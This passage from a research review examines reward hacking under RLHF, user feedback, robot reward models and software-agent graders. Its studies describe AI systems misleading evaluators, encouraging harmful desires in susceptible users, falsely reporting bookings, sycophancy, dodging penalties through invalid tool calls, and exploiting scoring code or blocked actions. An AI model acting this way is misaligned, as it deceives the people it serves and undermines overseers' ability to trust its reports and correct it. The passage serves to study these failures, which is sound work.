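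### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead real people. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, by prompting them to deceive, training them on bad examples or rewarding a known flaw.

The experiment used two tasks, each with a different 7-billion-parameter model. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

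For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the two-test rule correlated with human verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). The programming result therefore comes from a hand-written rule that imitates human checking, not from a learned reward model.

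Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
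|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong more than half the time. If correctness had stayed the same, the figures for that case would mean that readers approved about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and rejected about 5 more right ones. In the other two cases, nearly all the extra errors were approvals of wrong outputs.

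Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Nor did a few gullible people cause the rise in errors, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after training. Models that the team trained on the true measure of correctness became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

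The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence included plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. The models could mislead evaluators without any intention to deceive, because training made convincing arguments and test-passing programs more likely. These outputs also misled evaluators who had no part in the training.

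Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

The experiment used two tasks, small models and short time limits. More time would presumably have helped the evaluators, but the effect still appeared with the task-specific reward model, which was trained on judgments made without a time limit. There seems to be no direct replication with human evaluators. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a related behaviour, in which a model only appears to comply with a request. It found no significant difference between models before and after DPO training,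 but it compared only six public checkpoints and used no human raters, so it only weakly qualifies the earlier result.

### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

Developers can also train on feedback from a product's users, which is free and reflects what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. One language model played the assistant, and another played the user and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the assistant on these ratings without a separate reward model, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the cycle.

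The experiments used four kinds of conversation in which what users approved of could differ from what benefited them. In the first, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful desire, such as a return to drug use. In the second, they asked for an opinion on politics, and in the third, for advice about trying something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error.

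The assistant began as a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging the harmful desires, agreeing with extreme political views and reporting bookings it had not made. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

Every user is unlikely to reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most simulated users disliked harmful encouragement, but a minority, whose background descriptions made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the trained assistant encouraged their harmful desires while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even without being told that these users were gullible, because other differences in their descriptions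 were enough to distinguish them.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 40% of the time. Other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and good advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets 79.2% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. But if the assistant can tell the groups apart, it can get 80.2% by giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users and good advice to everyone else. A developer would probably welcome that one-point rise. The behaviour that gets the most approval from each group depends only on that group's preferences, so a smaller susceptible group would slow learning without changing what training eventually favours.

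Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the problem. The trained assistants often scored no worse than the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of therapy users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did not remove most of the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

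Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini review conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every task. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but the assistant became harmful by learning from borderline ones that had passed. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant began to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble detecting this harm.

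Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) later found the same displacement with a conventional reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so RLHF does not always make a model sound overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere. The difference appears only in the responses of the policy trained on the corrected reward.

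The simulated users are the weakest part of the study by Williams and colleagues. Their preferences came from a language model, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience in the short term. The study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a susceptible group if one exists and leaves recognisable cues, but it can't show how large such groups are among real users. It also provides little evidence about long-term manipulation, because training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than training on shorter ones.

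### Approval before the consequences are known

Users usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this timing with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $500 when a suitable $400 product was available scored 0.8.

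One experiment trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a language model that played the customer and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. Training steadily raised satisfaction, but the true value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning that on average the customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. The damage extended beyond shopping, as the trained model also did worse than the original on a general test of truthfulness.

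Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the rating. After each conversation, a model simulated the purchase and its outcome, and the evaluator saw the outcome before giving a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true value rose together. The simulated television has its real features whatever the assistant claimed, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating. In a separate study, human participants who used the assistant trained this way made better purchases and were more satisfied with it. The method needs a trustworthy simulation of the outcome, which is easy to produce for a television's resolution and much harder for advice about a career or a relationship.

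### A reward model that predicted real users well

Meta has tested the approach on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a "Love Reaction", a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, combining the heart reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety and giving it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

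The reward model predicted real users' feedback well. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. The trained policies also received more hearts when the team randomly assigned users to the three versions. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was one heart per thousand messages, the larger gain is about one extra heart in every 3,600 messages.

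Both versions scored lower for helpfulness and safety than the version trained without the heart reward, and helpfulness fell further when the heart reward had the higher weight. Replies became more cheerful, and heavy optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart when closing a friendly conversation, so the reward model could use a farewell to predict a heart. This resembles causal Goodhart, because the policy added the farewell without the qualities that had earned the heart. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Removing such examples from its training data hardly helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

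Replies that get more hearts are not necessarily better. Han and colleagues chose the signal partly because it correlated with continued use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people can also keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored it for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that its behaviour was unacceptable. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

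In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers had also changed how the model used memory and given it fresher data. OpenAI had used such ratings before, since the earlier post describes them as an established part of how it shapes its models.

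Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

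The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model had been trained partly to earn approval, and these measures also partly reflect it, so a reply that pleased users for the wrong reason would do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic and that its tests missed the change. It is much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have produced the sycophancy. It believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad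 effect. Neither account reports retraining the model with one change removed, so the contribution of the thumbs reward remains unknown.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on what programmers do as well as on what they rate. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit, which the user can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

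0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the policy's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. A formula computes the reward directly from each user's action, so there is no reward model. Cursor released an updated model and gathered new data from it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

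Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond over billions of tokens of work, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs coding tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a user trial of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

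Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to issue invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so they never earned a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than no score. Each penalised failure makes real attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability shifts to invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

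In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so this exploit is harder to recognise than a broken call. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more and more questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

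### Users as a check and as a target

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users object when they can't get something done, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state.

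The effect of training on user feedback also depends on what users can see when they respond. Someone who asked for an edit and received a broken command or another question knows that the work isn't done. A traveller who has just read a false booking confirmation has no reason to complain until later. In the therapy conversations, the susceptible user is pleased with the harmful reply and may never object to it. The traveller and the susceptible user therefore both give feedback that rewards the behaviour that harms them.

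In the GPT-4o episode, users' approval probably helped make the model sycophantic and certainly helped justify its release. Reports from a much larger group of users were among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. People who use a model for several days can notice that it praises everything, which a thumbs-up on one reply does not capture.

Fast updates help developers correct exploits, but they also favour rewards that arrive quickly. At five hours per cycle, Composer could go through more than 30 updates before anyone discovers a bug that takes a week to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent and more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose more failures if users can assess the result. But the students who tested misleading programs approved nearly half of the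 wrong ones, even though they could run the code.

Users are also easier to target than paid raters. As Williams and colleagues point out, a policy normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common to raters. But an agent can learn a good deal about a particular user from their messages and any stored memory of earlier conversations. An agent trained on live feedback could therefore behave well with the users most likely to report a problem and badly with those least likely to notice one. Developers would hardly see this in average approval, so they would have to examine the agent's behaviour separately for different groups of users.

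## Learned rewards for robots

While developing RLHF in 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to grasp an object. People compared short video clips of the arm, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the arm learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the people watching the clips into thinking it was grasping the object.

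A robot's goal concerns something in the physical world, such as whether a gripper holds a ball, but its reward model receives only observations, usually camera images. If a real grasp and a fake one produce the same image, any reward model that relies on that image must give them the same score. More comparisons can't fix this, though a second camera or a touch sensor in the gripper might. In other cases, the images show the difference but the reward model misses it, and better training can correct that.

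### From video to reward

Many recent reward models for robots are vision-language models, meaning language models that also accept images. They take frames from the robot's camera and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and output a score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that give a whole attempt one score from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction changed, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three separate models for use during an attempt. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 10%, and one detects whether the task is complete.

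Progress labels are cheap because a successful demonstration supplies its own, if one assumes that later frames are closer to the goal. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used this assumption to train VLAC, a model that compares two frames. For frames i and i + Δt of a video with T frames, the label is

c = Δt/(T − i)

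In a 100-frame video, going from frame 20 to frame 40 counts as 20/80, or 25% of the remaining work. Going back from frame 40 to frame 20 counts as −20/60, or −33%. If VLAC reproduced these labels exactly, a robot that repeatedly moved a cup forward and back would lose reward overall. The labels are wrong wherever a demonstrator hesitated or took a detour. Zhai and colleagues corrected some of these cases by setting the label to zero when two frames were almost identical.

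Reinforcement learning then works much as it does for text, except that the reward model scores a robot's attempt at a task, or moments within it, instead of a written response. Many robot policies use diffusion to turn random noise into a sequence of actions. Lee and colleagues kept such a policy fixed and trained a second network to choose the noise it starts from, which tends to keep the robot close to movements it learned from demonstrations.

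Speed also matters because the robot needs scores while it is moving. Wu and colleagues' progress model took about 0.36 seconds per query, so in simulation they queried it every ten steps and reused the score in between. Their frame-comparison model took about seven seconds.

### Teaching a reward model what failure looks like

Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which teach a reward model little about failure. Lee and colleagues turned successful demonstrations into examples of failure in two ways. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the robot finished the task. Together with real evaluation runs that people had scored, these made a dataset of 54,135 examples.

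When Lee and colleagues left out the artificial failures, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The error hardly changed on the real evaluation runs, which all came from one type of robot, so natural failures from that type were enough for it but not for other types.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) played sections of real videos backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. A reversed or shortened video of a success never shows an accident such as a cup slipping out of a gripper, so *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produced physical failures in a simulator. It shifted the target of a grasp so that the gripper closed on air, turned off collision avoidance so that the arm hit something, or rotated the arm until it dropped the object. Automatic checks removed runs in which the change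 failed to cause the intended accident. In the remaining runs, the progress label rises until the accident and then decays.

Leaving out failure examples raised the average error of Fang and colleagues' reward model from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. What the model learned from simulated failures transferred only partly to real video. Its error was 0.081 on runs from their main simulator and 0.259 on runs from DROID, a collection of real-robot videos. All seven models they compared it with did worse on both. The designers also chose which failures to simulate, and a policy in training may produce others.

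### How accurate the scores are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real-robot examples whose scores a person had checked. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, but it had helped to create and check the labels, which may have favoured it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91.

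An average error below one point can include serious mistakes, and Lee and colleagues describe three by the Gemini model. In one video, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and the model gave it 2. In the third, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel, but the toy was still in the air above the towel at the end, and the model again gave 5.

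Lee and colleagues also asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects correctly, but for the closed drawer it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. For the opened drawer, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The model seems to have described what usually happens in such videos instead of what happened in these. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

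The wording of the instruction can also change the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRMBench, which pairs 2,390 robot trajectories with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Some rewordings use synonyms, some change the sentence structure, and some describe the desired result instead of the action. Three language models checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. In a sample, the models caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that people had flagged as changing the meaning.

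Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction when a model scored the same trajectory 1 or 2 under one wording of the instruction and 4 or 5 under another. GPT-5.1's scores were contradictory on 15% of trajectories when the rewordings used synonyms. When the instruction switched between action and result, the figure was 30% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A trajectory has about nine rewordings on average and one disagreement is enough to count, so these figures are higher than the chance that a single rewording reverses the verdict. That chance was 10% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

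Lee and colleagues' two reward models contradicted themselves on 3% of trajectories with synonyms and 9–11% with the larger change. These models had an advantage because RoboRMBench takes its videos from the same collections as their training data. In a test of best-of-n selection, Jeung and colleagues found that among models with similar average error, those with more contradictions picked worse trajectories.

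A robot can't choose its instruction, so it can't exploit these contradictions directly. But if developers train with one fixed wording, the robot will exploit any behaviour the reward model overrates under that wording. Varying the wording turns much of the error into noise, which slows learning but gives the robot less to exploit.

### Real robots that improved

Despite these errors, robots have learned real tasks from such scores. Zhai and colleagues trained robots on four physical manipulation tasks with VLAC's progress estimates as the reward. Success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. People then supplied demonstrations, returned the robot to situations it needed to practise, and guided it through difficult parts. This help made learning about 50% more efficient and brought success as high as 100%.

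Three other teams tested learned rewards on physical tasks.

| Task | Reward model | Success without it | Success with it | Trials per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move toy monkey to towel | RoboReward 8B | 5% | 50% | 20 |
| Open drawer | RoboReward 8B | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | Large Reward Models | 38% | 57% | 60 |
| Stack can on cube | Large Reward Models | 43% | 55% | 60 |
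| Open drawer | Large Reward Models | 47% | 62% | 60 |
| Pull tissue from box | Large Reward Models | 8% | 88% | 60 |
| Stack cups | DenseReward | 60% | 80% | 10 |
| Put ball in basket | DenseReward | 40% | 70% | 10 |

"Without it" means the policy before further training in the first six rows, and the same reinforcement learning without the progress scores for DenseReward. Those last two gains are only two and three extra successes in ten trials, which could easily be chance.

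Lee and colleagues also trained the robot with a person's judgements as the reward, which raised success to 75% on the monkey task and 90% on the drawer. RoboReward achieved most of what human scoring did, while training against the Gemini model reached only 10% and 45%. The reward model that did better on the benchmark also produced the more successful robot, though two reward models and two tasks are thin evidence for a general rule. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's success.

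Wu and colleagues' physical experiment put much less pressure on the reward model. They recorded 60 attempts per task, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones more often. The robot never trained on new attempts with the updated policy, so it had little chance to find the reward model's errors. The choice of reward model still mattered. When the team scored the same attempts with Qwen3-VL, the general model they had built theirs from, success fell from 43% to 32% on the can task and from 47% to 18% on the drawer task. On the tissue task, Qwen3-VL did slightly better than their own model.

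Wu and colleagues found a smaller gain from online reinforcement learning in simulation. Training on their progress reward raised the success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while training on the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. Each figure comes from one trained policy and varied by two or three points between evaluations. Training on the sum of the three learned rewards gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

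Fang and colleagues limited the reward a robot could get from a false progress score. For each step before completion, the robot received −1 plus the progress score, which can't exceed 1, so it kept losing a little reward if it hovered just short of the goal. The step that completed the task had no such penalty. The robot therefore still needed a separate signal that the task was complete, and the learned reward only guided it towards completion.

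Schroeder and colleagues used their reward model as the only source of reward for robots that began with random movements. The robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks across four simulators and one real-robot setting. When other models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the reward, the robots learned fewer than ten tasks, and their policies often exploited those models' perceptual errors. The real-robot experiments used only one training run per task.

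### A failure that rises with success

In the worst case, the learned reward rises while the robot achieves nothing. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's scores never completed the task, even though its predicted reward increased throughout training. Checking the success rate would have revealed the failure.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that such a check misses. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a public reward model. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the same training used the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6, which is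 within the margin of error. RoboReward 8B produced the same pattern as Robometer.

Robometer had looked accurate before training. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. Against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, a success scored higher only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts were 17% of all failures, and the overall accuracy is a weighted average:

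0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

So the reward model could be almost guessing about one kind of failure and still have a good overall score.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores below success. In an invented example with similar starting rates, 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in other ways. The other failures score 0.2.

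| Penalty λ | Success and wrong drawer, if they score 0.8 and 0.7 | Success and wrong drawer, if they score 0.7 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 17%, 14% | 17%, 14% |
| 0.5 | 35%, 23% | 29%, 29% |
| 0.2 | 59%, 29% | 37%, 50% |
| 0.05 | 90%, 10% | 14%, 86% |

With moderate optimisation, success and wrong-drawer attempts both become more common, whichever scores slightly higher, because they replace attempts that achieve nothing. Once few of those are left, each outcome can grow mainly by replacing the other. Success eventually dominates if it scores slightly higher, but if the wrong drawer does, success rises and then falls, as true quality does in the experiments on text. A developer who stopped at λ = 0.5 would see success rising in both cases and couldn't tell from that alone which outcome scored higher.

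Luo and colleagues also applied the explanation to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. They used the untrained policy's attempts to correctly predict which of three arrangements would lead to exploitation. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

They then ran the drawer policies on a real Franka arm for 120 trials per condition. The policy without reinforcement learning opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on true completion. The fault therefore carried over to hardware, though all the training took place in simulation.

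Luo and colleagues also found a correction for this fault. They rendered each attempt again with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position, then scored the new images. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer now appeared to change nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. The method needs a way to redraw the scene. It also hides any damage to the other objects, so a robot that knocked over a glass on the way to the drawer would lose no reward.

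### New cameras, objects, robots and tasks

A reward model may be accurate in one laboratory and unreliable in another. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the average error of their best model ranged from 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place videos to 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. The two sets with the highest errors had each supplied fewer than 170 training examples, which suggests that lack of data was part of the problem. But the model did much better on other sets that were just as small. The sets also differ in camera position, objects, robot and task, so the benchmark can't show how much each contributes to the error.

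Each kind of change can cause its own errors. Moving the camera can hide whether the task succeeded, since a toy held over a towel looks much like a toy resting on it when seen from directly above. A new object may resemble the target, as one of the decoy cubes did. A robot with a larger hand may hide the object as it grasps it. A new task can make a familiar cue misleading, since a gripper touching a drawer's handle usually means progress when the goal is to open the drawer but not when the goal is to clean it.

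Training the robot also changes the videos that the reward model scores, but this does not always make the scores less accurate. Wu and colleagues compared their progress model's scores with simulator data before and after reinforcement learning. The chance that the model scored a successful state above an unsuccessful one rose from 87% to 95%. The trained policy reached successful and nearly finished states more often, and these may have been easier to score. The result comes from 80 trajectories and a short training run, so it is weak evidence of what a policy would find after much longer optimisation.

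False positives, where the reward model approves a failure, matter more in training than their frequency suggests. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and its reward model approves 90% of successes and 5% of failures. It then approves 45 successes and about 48 failures, so more than half of its approvals are wrong. If those errors are random, training can still work, because a success is 18 times as likely to be approved as a failure.

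If the same 48 errors all come from one manoeuvre that always looks like success on camera, the reward model rewards that manoeuvre every time, more reliably than it rewards real success. Training will then favour the manoeuvre, and as the robot repeats it, the share of failures that the model rewards climbs from 5% towards 100%. A missed success usually does less damage, because it slows learning but doesn't give the robot a new behaviour to repeat.

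### Short training runs and laboratory precautions

Robots have had few chances to find such manoeuvres in physical training. Zhai and colleagues' robots needed only 200 attempts, and Fang and colleagues' robot made about 20 attempts at stacking cups and 10 at putting the ball in the basket. Researchers have shown that learned rewards make errors when scoring real robots, and that a policy can exploit those errors in simulation and repeat the behaviour on hardware. Nobody seems to have published an over-optimisation curve for a physical robot, which would plot learned reward against true success over long physical training.

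Laboratory trials also have protections that don't depend on the reward. The tasks involve toys, cups and drawers on a table, and Lee and colleagues limited each attempt to 70 steps. In a typical laboratory, someone puts the objects back between attempts and can press an emergency stop, and the robot's controller limits its force and speed. With these protections, a wrongly rewarded attempt usually wastes some time but does little other harm.

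Resets also start each attempt from a similar arrangement, so one mistake doesn't carry over into the next. A robot in a home would have to continue from whatever state it had created, which may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Force limits would still prevent some injuries, but they wouldn't prevent harm that takes little force, such as putting the wrong pills in someone's medicine box.

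## Software agents that exploit their graders

A software agent can make many thousands of attempts at a task, whereas a physical robot may get only a few hundred. The agent's command line may also give it access to the tests, the answers or the scoring script, while a robot usually can't reach the program that scores it. In most published cases of software agents exploiting a grader, the grader was a set of tests, a rubric or a judging model. Few involve a reward model fitted to human preferences.

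Some of this evidence applies to learned preference models. An algorithm such as GRPO uses only the score, so it reinforces a successful exploit regardless of what produced the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that every grader compresses many qualities of good work into a few numbers. A valid proof and a fabricated one can therefore get the same score.

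How often agents exploit tests is a poor guide to how often they would exploit a preference model. A program that quits before its tests run may pass every time, but a preference model that takes the code as input might well give it a low score. The same preference model might overrate a confident but false report of the work, which would not affect the test results.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a faulty reward model that OpenAI built to give its models a "nerdy" personality. It scored outputs higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures, so the models trained against it began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit too. Training only had to shift the policy towards a feature that scored well, whereas coding agents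 often take several deliberate steps to get around a test.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents exploiting their graders in both training and evaluations, where the exploits matter for different reasons. Training reinforces a successful exploit. An evaluation doesn't update the model, so an exploit there distorts the measurement of the model's abilities and is evidence of how the model already behaves.

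### Deliberate shortcuts

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. When METR asked, the models recognised that this behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating.

Instructions did little to stop the model from exploiting the grader. In one set of METR's trials, which Rogero reproduces, it did so in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was 95% when the model was told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, 80% when it was told not to cheat, and 70% when it was told not to reward hack.

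*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tool-use tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with functions that affected the agent's evaluation. According to Rogero's summary, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits, often presenting them as legitimate problem-solving. Some models that behaved well on the standard tasks exploited the harder versions.

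Blocking one action can lead an agent to try another. Rogero cites a Qwen Team report that when developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, the agents looked for other commands that would achieve the same thing.

### How training settles on an exploit

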